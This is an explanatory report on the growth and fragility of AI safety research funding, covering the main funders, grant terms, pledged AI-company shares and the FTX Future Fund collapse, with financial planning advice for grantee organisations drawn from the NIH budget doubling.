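AI safety research studies how to keep advanced AI systems reliable and under human control. Its funding is growing much faster than NIH's budget did during the doubling. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, committed $168 million to technical safety research, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026 (Coefficient Giving, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). That would be a nearly sixfold increase in two years, whereas NIH's budget took five years to double.

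### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mainly gives away money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The table's estimates for Coefficient Giving and other funders come from *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in mid-2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
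| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| Manifund and BlueDot Impact | 6 | 10 |
| **Total** | **541** | **1,780** |

Coefficient Giving's share falls from about 74% to 56%, but the estimates for the next two funders are weak. The bulletin's figure for Longview, which mostly advises wealthy donors, assumes that the second half of 2026 will match the first. Its figure for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, starts from the $130 million in grants it was finalising for "AI resilience". Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* says this programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so safety research may receive much less than $250 million.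 The totals also count some money twice, because some of these funders give to each other.

The table leaves out governments. In July 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. It awarded £27 million, £5.6 million of it from OpenAI, to its first 60 projects, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The fund received more than 800 applications, so about 7% succeeded, compared with about 20% at NIH in 2006.

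UK AISI said then that applications for the next round would open in the summer. It now considers a similar programme in 2026 unlikely but expects to offer other academic grants, according to *The Alignment Project*. A research group that had hired someone in the hope of a second-round grant would have had to find the salary elsewhere.

### Grant terms

AI safety grants are usually shorter than NIH grants and pay much less towards indirect costs. The last column shows what a university would receive for indirect costs on 1 million dollars or pounds of direct costs, if all of those costs were eligible.

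| Funder | Usual length | Indirect costs allowed | On 1 million of direct costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 4–5 years | Negotiated rate, here 55% | 550,000 |
| Coefficient Giving | 2–3 years in two recent large grants | 10% of direct costs | 100,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 1–3 years | 10% of the whole award | 111,000 |
| UK AISI | 6–24 months, normally 1 year | 20% of labour costs, or a calculated amount | 140,000 if labour is 70% of direct costs |

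Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* sets a limit on indirect costs for universities and community colleges. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, offered two sizes of grant in its 2026 call, one of up to $1 million and the other of $1 million to $5 million or more. It also runs a joint call for research on how AI systems interact, described in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, with grants of up to $1 million for one or two years.

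During the Second World War, the American government paid universities a flat 50% of direct costs for overhead, according to *Indirect Cost Recovery in Research Funding*. At a flat rate of 10%, a university has to subsidise most of the overhead of AI safety research unless it can charge more items directly to the grant.

Since November 2025, Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences has required at least 15% for indirect costs on foundation grants, under a pilot policy described in its *Indirect Costs*. On $1 million of direct costs, a funder that pays 10% leaves Harvard $50,000 short of this minimum. The researcher may accept the grant only by recovering the difference another way, such as by charging part of a professor's term-time salary to the grant. Critics of NIH argued that high indirect cost rates encouraged universities to charge salaries to grants, but a low cap can have the same effect.

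Charging salaries to AI safety grants saves a university money even without Harvard's rule. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026) allows budgets to include staff salaries, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students, and does not ask the university to share the cost. A grant that covers a $100,000 salary brings in $110,000 at a 10% overhead rate, compared with $155,000 at NIH's typical rate.

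UK AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient has reported on its progress, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*. A group with a one-year, £1 million grant would spend about £83,000 each month before it could claim the money back. A university can easily advance this money, but a small nonprofit needs savings. It cannot build those savings from the grant, because UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* excludes contingency costs. The guidance also excludes equipment and buildings for long-term use, on the grounds that projects last only four to six months, although the application page allows up to two years.

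### Pledges and payments

Far more money may come from people and institutions that own shares in AI companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. The table lists the value of the shares separately from what their owners have done with them. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) is the table's source for Anthropic.

| Source | Value of shares ($ billion) | Position in late 2026 |
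|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven founders | 112 | Pledge to give, not legally binding |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 74 | Shares transferred, no timetable for giving |
| Anthropic employees' pledges | 23 | Most shares locked until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for employees | 53 | Depends on the employees' pledges |
| OpenAI Foundation | 167 | $1 billion in grants approved in eight months |

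These values come from different dates and share prices, so they should not be added together. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their shares. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledge at nearly $80 billion, based on the last private share price in October. At the public offering price a few weeks later, it was worth $112 billion. The founders can withdraw the pledge, have not chosen recipients, and may have to wait up to a year before they can sell all their shares.

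Anthropic has not reserved any of this money for AI safety research. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that the company's fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits or give money directly to groups of people, such as workers harmed by AI. Employees can put their shares in donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity but have no minimum yearly payout. Still, even a small part of the money would change the field. The company fund, the employees' pledges and the match came to about $144 billion at the share price of 23 November, and 1% of that is more than Coefficient Giving expects to commit this year.

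Wealth like the OpenAI Foundation's can be slow to turn into grants. The foundation held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025 and gave away about $41 million that year, or about $1 for every $4,000 it held, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It has since sped up, approving $1 billion in the eight months to December 2026 and paying out several hundred million of it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same tax filing. It plans to spend $25 billion on AI resilience and medical research but has not said by when.

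### What recipients have taken on

Coefficient Giving has encouraged its strongest grantees to plan for more computing and higher salaries. Most of its grants of over $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026. The largest for AI safety is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Timaeus, a research group that began in 2023 with $143,000, has merged with Resolution, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*.

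Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks progress in AI, is roughly tripling its capacity. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended $68 million for it over three years, or about $23 million a year, up from less than $8.5 million a year over the previous four. Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. When these grants end, Epoch and Redwood will together need about $58 million a year from other grants or donors to keep spending at the same rate.

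FAR.AI, another independent research nonprofit, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025 from several funders, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Losing one grant would be less dangerous for FAR.AI than for a group with a single funder, unless Coefficient Giving supplies most of the total.

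These figures show how much money the groups expect, but not how much of it they have already promised to employees, landlords and computing companies. American charities' yearly tax returns show their number of employees, spending on rent and net assets, but not when their leases or employment contracts end. A charity may also record a three-year grant as income in the first year, so money it needs for next year's salaries can look like savings. The returns also appear late. The OpenAI Foundation's figures for 2025 reached the press in December 2026, and most of the commitments AI safety groups made in 2026 will not be visible until late 2027.

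The finances of university groups are even harder to follow, because their staff costs, rent and savings are normally combined with the rest of the university's in its accounts. UK AISI's first round included a project at Stanford, led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, on making the results of AI training more predictable. A grant on UK AISI's normal terms can pay a few researchers for a year, but it could not support a new professorship. A university that relied on such a grant to appoint a professor would be taking the same risk as a medical school that hired on an R01, with much less time before the renewal.

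### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

AI safety groups have already lost a major funder, the FTX Future Fund. The fund began making grants in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including through AI safety research. Its money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It planned to give at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, by the end of the year, according to EA Forum's *Future Fund*.

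The fund moved quickly. It held an open call for applications that closed in March, and it let selected individuals give out some of its money at their own discretion. In June its staff wrote that they wanted to carry out "bold and decisive tests of new funding models" (FTX Future Fund's first public update).

On 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, the whole FTX Future Fund team resigned. They wrote that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor", as reported in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022). By then the fund had made grants worth around $100 million across all its areas. That total does not separate money paid from money promised, so it does not show how much recipients lost.

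FTX's collapse also affected recipients who had already been paid. Open Philanthropy invited applications from groups and individuals who had never received their FTX-funded grants, and from those who had received the money but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. A medical school whose NIH grant ended in 2006 had to replace future income, but it did not have to consider returning the previous year's grant money.

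Open Philanthropy considered only work in its own areas, such as AI risk and biosecurity, and did not promise to replace every grant. It eventually gave $753,162 to help individuals change careers and recorded its support for organisations separately (Open Philanthropy).

The field now depends most on the funder that stepped in then, which is now called Coefficient Giving. If it stopped giving, no funder of similar size could step in to support its grantees. All the other funders in the bulletin's table together gave about $140 million in 2025, and would have had to give nearly four times as much to replace it. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's shareholders are rich enough to do so, but have not committed to it.

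### Where the comparison holds

Medical schools also depended on one main funder. But NIH spreads its money over almost 50,000 grants at more than 2,500 institutions, and Congress debates its budget in public every year. Coefficient Giving relies mainly on two donors, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, so it can act fast. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to set up an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety. A private donor can stop funding just as quickly. Since 2025, the American government has also cancelled and suspended research grants at short notice, so NIH's advantage in stability is smaller than it was in 2003.

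A medical school that loses grants still has patients, students and often an endowment. An independent research nonprofit usually has none of these.

#### Growth ahead of the money

Like the universities that built during the doubling, Coefficient Giving is expanding partly because it expects more money, in this case from other donors. It says it does not know how much will come or when, but argues that organisations should start before the money arrives because they need time to hire and plan. If the new donors choose other causes, the groups that grew will face a shortfall, like the medical schools that planned for 30% more NIH funding.

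Coefficient Giving has a better argument for rapid expansion than the medical schools had. It believes that AI could transform the world within a few years, in which case safety research done now is worth much more than research done in ten years. A funder with this view might reasonably pay for rapid growth even if it expected a sharp contraction later. Its grantees' employees would still lose their jobs in the contraction, and if the transformation took 20 years, the field would have fewer experienced people when it needed them.

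#### The delay before a cut is felt

When NIH's budget stopped growing, new awards fell immediately because NIH had to pay instalments on existing grants first. Coefficient Giving's figures are for commitments, which probably include the full value of multi-year grants. If so, it can commit another $1 billion in 2027 without reducing new grants, and this part of NIH's problem does not apply to it.

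The full commitments create a different problem, because recipients may keep growing after their funder has cut back. The figures assume that recipients spend half of every grant in the year of the award and half in the next. Those for 2027 and 2028 also assume that Coefficient Giving halves its grants.

| Year | New commitments ($ million) | Spending by recipients ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 351 | 260 |
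| 2026 | 1,000 | 676 |
| 2027 | 500 | 750 |
| 2028 | 500 | 500 |

Spending rises by 11% in the year of the cut and falls by a third the year after. Groups that looked only at their bank balances in 2027 would see no reason to stop hiring. Many large grants also began within months of each other, so most of them will come up for renewal in 2028 and 2029.

#### Buildings and debt

The lessons of the NIH doubling apply least well to buildings, because a funder that pays a flat 10% for overhead does not raise that rate when a university puts up a new building. At that rate, a university with $200 million a year in direct costs would receive $20 million for all its overhead. Debt payments on a $100 million laboratory, at $6.5 million a year, would use almost a third of that.

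Most AI safety researchers need desks and computers, which a group can rent. A long office lease is still effectively a debt, and a group with no other income would find it harder to pay than a university would find it to repay a bond. But an office is easier to sublet than a laboratory built to contain dangerous germs.

#### Staff and computing

Biologists who lost their grants after 2003 faced a crowded academic job market, but AI safety researchers have better prospects outside their field. Coefficient Giving supports higher salaries so that its grantees can compete for staff, and it hopes to persuade employees of leading AI companies to start safety projects. Researchers also move from safety groups to AI companies, so one who loses a post has a good chance of finding another. Research groups are less well protected, because their best people can leave at the first sign of trouble and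 salaries high enough to keep them use up the group's money faster.

Computing is the easiest cost for a group to cut. UK AISI offers cloud computing credits, and Schmidt Sciences either pays for computing or lends its own machines. If a grant ends, a group that rents by the hour can stop the same day, whereas the University of Virginia still had to heat and maintain its empty laboratories. A long contract can remove this flexibility. If a group commits to $5 million a year for three years to get a lower price, then loses its funding after one year, it still owes $10 million unless the supplier lets it cancel or resell the time.

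Safety researchers' outside job offers and new donations to their groups also depend on the same industry. Anthropic's shares fell from $111.50 at the open on 19 November to $87.64 at the close on 23 November, which cut the value of the pledged shares by about a fifth. A long fall in the value of AI companies could reduce donations to safety groups while the companies were hiring fewer people. Medical schools had no comparable link between their main funder and their scientists' other potential employers.

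## Rules for growing on temporary AI safety money

Many of the large grants that AI safety groups received in 2026 will end in 2028 or 2029, and the groups cannot be sure of renewals. They can still calculate their exposure if the money stops, which is their obligations due after the last signed payment minus their unrestricted reserves (savings they can spend on anything). The medical schools' experience suggests several ways to keep exposure low, though all of them have drawbacks.

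### Two plans for the same grant

Suppose a new research centre has a signed grant of $4 million a year for three years. Under Plan A, it spends the whole grant, including $3 million a year on staff. It signs a five-year lease at $0.5 million a year and promises its staff about two and a half months' notice pay, or $0.6 million in total. Under Plan B, it spends $3.4 million a year and saves the rest. Its lease ends with the grant, and it would owe its smaller staff $0.45 million in notice pay.

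| When the grant ends ($ million) | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Spent over three years | 12.0 | 10.2 |
| Rent still owed | 1.0 | 0 |
| Notice pay owed | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Unrestricted reserves | 0 | 1.8 |
| **Exposure** | **1.6** | **−1.35** |

Under Plan A, the centre owes $1.6 million and has nothing to pay it with. Under Plan B, it can pay all its debts and still have $1.35 million, enough for nearly five months of running costs while it looks for another funder, but it spends 15% less on its work each year.

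The result depends on counting every promise, including a promise of several years of support to a doctoral student admitted in the last year of a university centre's grant.

### Signed income

Medical schools hired and borrowed against NIH money that Congress had not promised. A safer rule is to sign no lease, loan or employment contract that outlasts the income a funder has already committed in writing. A three-year lease would remove $1 million of Plan A's exposure without reducing the centre's research.

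A grant's assured income can be smaller than the announced total. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the total depends on how well the organisation hires and how much computing it needs. A group with such a grant should base its long-term commitments on the other $108 million. If it planned on the full $160 million, it would commit 48% more than its assured income.

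Donations from the owners of AI companies are much less certain. In September, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) estimated the next wave of money at $40 billion a year, but that money depended on two stock-market listings. Anthropic has since listed its shares, yet nonprofits are not counting on an immediate windfall, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

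Short commitments can be expensive. Suppose a landlord charges $0.55 million a year on a three-year lease and $0.5 million on a five-year one. By choosing the shorter lease, the centre would pay an extra $150,000 to avoid a possible $1 million bill for the last two years' rent, which is worthwhile if the chance of losing the grant is above 15%. If the centre could recover half of that rent by subletting, the chance would have to be above 30%. Researchers on three-year contracts may also leave early for permanent jobs.

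### Reserves and grant terms

In *Issues in Science and Technology*, Freeman and Van Reenen proposed a way to soften the end of a funding boom. Funders would add "stabilization overhead" to research grants, and universities would have to save this money to support researchers when budgets levelled off. Plan B's savings are equivalent to an extra payment of about 18% on the centre's running costs.

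They are also consistent with ordinary advice to charities. Propel Nonprofits' *Nonprofit Operating Reserves and Policy Examples* (2024) gives three to six months of expenses as a common goal and two years' budget as the upper limit. Groups that rely on periodic grants need more than those with steady income. Plan B's $1.8 million would cover a little over six months, not counting notice pay. Reserves are meant for temporary problems, so if no new funder appears, the centre should use the money to close in an orderly way.

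The centre can save only if its grant terms allow it. Under Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, a group with a restricted grant must return whatever it has not spent or "formally committed" by the end date, unless it gets an extension. Plan B would fail under these terms. After three years of doing less research to save $1.8 million, the centre would have to return the money and would have no reserves to cover the $0.45 million it owed in notice pay. The FAQ distinguishes restricted grants, which pay for particular work, from general support, which a group can spend on any of its work.

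Under the FAQ's definition, a signed contract is a commitment, so the centre could probably keep money for rent it had already agreed to pay, but not for an unforeseen emergency. This gives groups with restricted grants a reason to sign longer contracts, even though shorter ones would keep them more flexible.

Indirect payments are too small to solve the problem. Coefficient Giving typically limits them to 15% of direct costs for organisations other than universities, which is at most $0.52 million of a restricted grant of $4 million a year. Even if the centre had no overhead and could save all of this, it would fall short of the $0.6 million a year that Plan B requires. The British government's Alignment Project does not pay contingency costs.

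The centre could ask for part of its grant as general support, or for a separate grant to start a reserve. At least a month before the end date, it could also ask Coefficient Giving for an extension to keep using the balance for the same project. It cannot rely on getting one, because the funder has to agree.

In *Charity reserves*, the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, accepts that some charities cannot build reserves because of their funders' terms. It still expects them to plan for a sudden closure and look for other sources of income. The Commission's definition of reserves excludes restricted funds and money needed for commitments not yet recorded as debts in the charity's accounts. A group that starts from this figure should not subtract those commitments again when it calculates its exposure.

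A reserve also has to keep its value when donors' wealth falls. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person who replied mentioned an AI model's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that some of the field's main donors are heavily exposed to AI. Cash is therefore a safer reserve than AI shares, because a safety group holding those shares could lose its savings and its funder in the same month.

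The main drawback of a reserve is that it delays research. If Plan B's grant ends, the centre can still spend its last $1.35 million on research, but up to three years later than it could have. If the funder renews the grant, the centre will have held back $1.8 million for an emergency that did not happen.

### Lapses in salary

As medical schools weakened the salary guarantees that came with tenure, professors bore more of the risk of losing a grant. An AI safety group should state in each employment contract who will pay the employee if a grant ends or arrives late, how much, and for how long. The group needs money to back any promise it makes, but without a promise it may have to offer higher salaries to attract people who have safer offers elsewhere.

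A funder can reduce this cost by deciding early. If it tells the Plan A centre three months before the grant ends that it will not renew, the centre can give notice immediately and pay its staff from the remaining grant money. The centre's exposure falls from $1.6 million to $1 million, at almost no cost to the funder. The centre would lose some work in those months because staff who know they are leaving will be looking for other jobs.

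The funder could also promise an exit grant, a final payment that helps a group close or find other support. Coefficient Giving does not promise exit grants or advance notice of a decision not to renew in its FAQ, so a group that wants either should ask for it before accepting the grant.

### Space

Universities that built laboratories took on most of the financial risk. In 1996 and 1997, biomedical research institutions borrowed about 9% of the cost of renovation, compared with nearly a third of the cost of new construction, according to NIH's 2001 working group.

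The working group estimated from its informal survey that research spending per square foot in existing buildings might rise by 25% to 50% before lack of space limited it. A growing AI safety group should therefore use its existing rooms more fully, then rent or convert others, and build only when it has income that will last as long as the debt.

A university can take this too far, as the University of California, San Francisco did when it ran out of offices before it built Mission Bay. Renting is also expensive for a group that survives. At $0.5 million a year, the centre would spend $15 million on rent over 30 years without owning the building.

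### Competitors' plans

After the doubling, medical schools planned for their grants to grow much faster than NIH's budget could support, so they could not all reach their targets.

AI safety groups are now in a similar position, because they and charities in global health and animal welfare all hope for donations from the owners of the same few companies. Pollard cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that wealth from leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Intended giving does not help a particular group if hundreds of others have made plans for the same money.

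Suppose funding for AI safety research grows by 50% before the centre's grant ends, but groups together ask for twice as much as funders now give. The average group would get three-quarters of what it asked for. The centre should therefore check whether it could survive on $3 million a year, even though the field would have more money.

A cautious group may lose out to bolder ones, since some institutions, such as Duke, won more NIH money even when the budget was flat. But a group that counts on doing as well as Duke should know that most of its competitors may be counting on the same thing.

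### The full cost of each hire

Rochester's medical school had to add 40 cents of its own to every grant dollar its new scientists won. An AI safety researcher doesn't need a biology laboratory, but AI safety grants also pay universities much less for indirect costs than NIH grants do.

Suppose a university hires a researcher whose project has $300,000 a year in direct costs and real overhead of 30%, or $90,000. A funder that pays 10% for overhead covers $30,000, leaving the university to pay the other $60,000 each year. The university also spends perhaps $50,000 upfront on recruitment and equipment. Over three years, it spends $230,000 on the researcher, or $2.3 million if it hires ten.

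A university should know this figure before it makes an offer, but it should not reject every candidate who would cost it money, because then it would hire almost nobody. Rochester accepted a loss on its recruits because it wanted to do more research.

### The case for spending quickly

A group that follows all these rules will grow more slowly, which may be a mistake if the next few years matter most. Resolution believes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could arrive within a few years. It argues that safety researchers need to work faster, at closer to the pace of the AI companies, which have more resources. Coefficient Giving confirmed Resolution's grant only six weeks after their first conversation.

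Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* used a mathematical model in 2022 to examine how quickly a funder should spend. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can. In the model, a single funder controls all the money the effective altruism community has set aside for reducing AI risk. The funder should spend most aggressively this decade if AGI arrives around 2030 and is hard to make safe. In an intermediate case, it should spend about 12% of its money a year. The best schedule typically did 5% to 15% better than spending only what the endowment earned, according to the version on LessWrong, a discussion site.

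A simpler model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* shows why. In it, philanthropists choose once per decade how much to spend on safety research and invest the rest. Their savings are worth a great deal if AI turns out well, but nothing if they do too little research and humanity dies out. If AGI is close, they have fewer chances to do the research later.

Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson think donors should save most of their money for now. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, they discuss investment returns of perhaps 10 to 100 times for donors who correctly expect AI to transform the world. Donors could then spend the money during the intelligence explosion, when AI systems would be improving AI very quickly and could do much of the work that now needs scarce staff. They think the case for waiting is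 much weaker for small donors.

According to Manifund, which distributes donations to AI safety projects, a draft of MacAskill's argument for saving suggested that a large donor might give 5% of its philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* recommends 30% to 50% instead. Other future donors already own AI shares, so their wealth would grow too. A donor who gives $1 billion today might provide half of this year's funding, but if everyone waited for a tenfold return, the same donor would provide $10 billion out of $1 trillion, or 1%.

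This comparison assumes that a donor's impact depends on their share of all funding. Manifund's argument requires only that donors fund the best projects first and that later money achieves less per dollar. The stronger assumption, taken literally, is hard to believe, because it implies that nothing more would get done if everyone gave ten times as much.

Its argument about time is stronger. New organisations have to work out what to do and earn trust, and money can do little to speed this up. *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* similarly argues that spending teaches other donors as well as the spender. MacAskill also worries that philanthropy may depend on learning from experience, which even very capable AI could not speed up.

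The next few years may also not be decisive. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* considers a case in which AI takes over all AI research only by the end of 2045. In that case, safety researchers would have about 20 more years to improve their understanding and build up resources.

All of this is about when a donor should spend, but a research group can spend quickly without leaving unpaid bills. Suppose the centre keeps Plan A's staff but signs a three-year lease and saves $0.2 million a year. When the grant ends, it has the $0.6 million it needs for notice pay and no unfunded commitments. It has spent 5% less than under Plan A, while Plan B would have spent 15% less. It would have no bridge funding, but a funder that expects the next few years to be decisive might reasonably accept this.

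The funder could instead promise to pay its grantees' closing costs, so that they can spend all their money. If it supported ten centres like the one in Plan A and did not renew three, exit grants would cost it $4.8 million, whereas ten Plan B centres would hold $18 million in reserves. But the promise is worthless if the funder collapses, as the FTX Future Fund did in 2022. The ten centres would then owe $16 million in closing costs between them. A group with only one funder should keep at least enough of its own money to pay its staff through their notice periods.

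### Computing instead of staff

Resolution says AI systems can now make real progress on theoretical safety research, and it plans to spend part of its grant on them. It will also pay for specialised chips to run small and medium-sized experiments. If other groups do the same, they will spend a larger share of their budgets on computing and may need fewer people.

Whether shifting money from payroll to computing lowers a group's exposure depends on the computing contract. Suppose the Plan A centre cuts its payroll from $3 million to $2 million a year and spends the difference on computing. If it rents computing by the month, its notice pay falls to $0.4 million and its exposure to $1.4 million. If it signs a contract that runs for a year after the grant ends, its exposure rises to $2.4 million.

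Rented computing also makes a reserve last longer. If a third of Plan B's running costs went on computing, pausing it would make the $1.35 million last about seven months instead of five. But if AI systems were doing much of the research, the pause would stop that work too.

The ability to rent computing may also weaken the argument for growing slowly. Freeman and Van Reenen argued for gradual growth partly because of the cost of recruiting and training people quickly, and a group can rent more computing without recruiting or training anyone. The group still needs people who can choose useful questions and tell whether the answers are right.

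These people may be expensive. Resolution pays much more than is usual at nonprofits and universities, and higher salaries mean more notice pay per person. If a centre replaced ten researchers with four who each earned twice as much, its payroll and notice pay would fall by only 20%, and it would lose a quarter of its research staff if one of them left.
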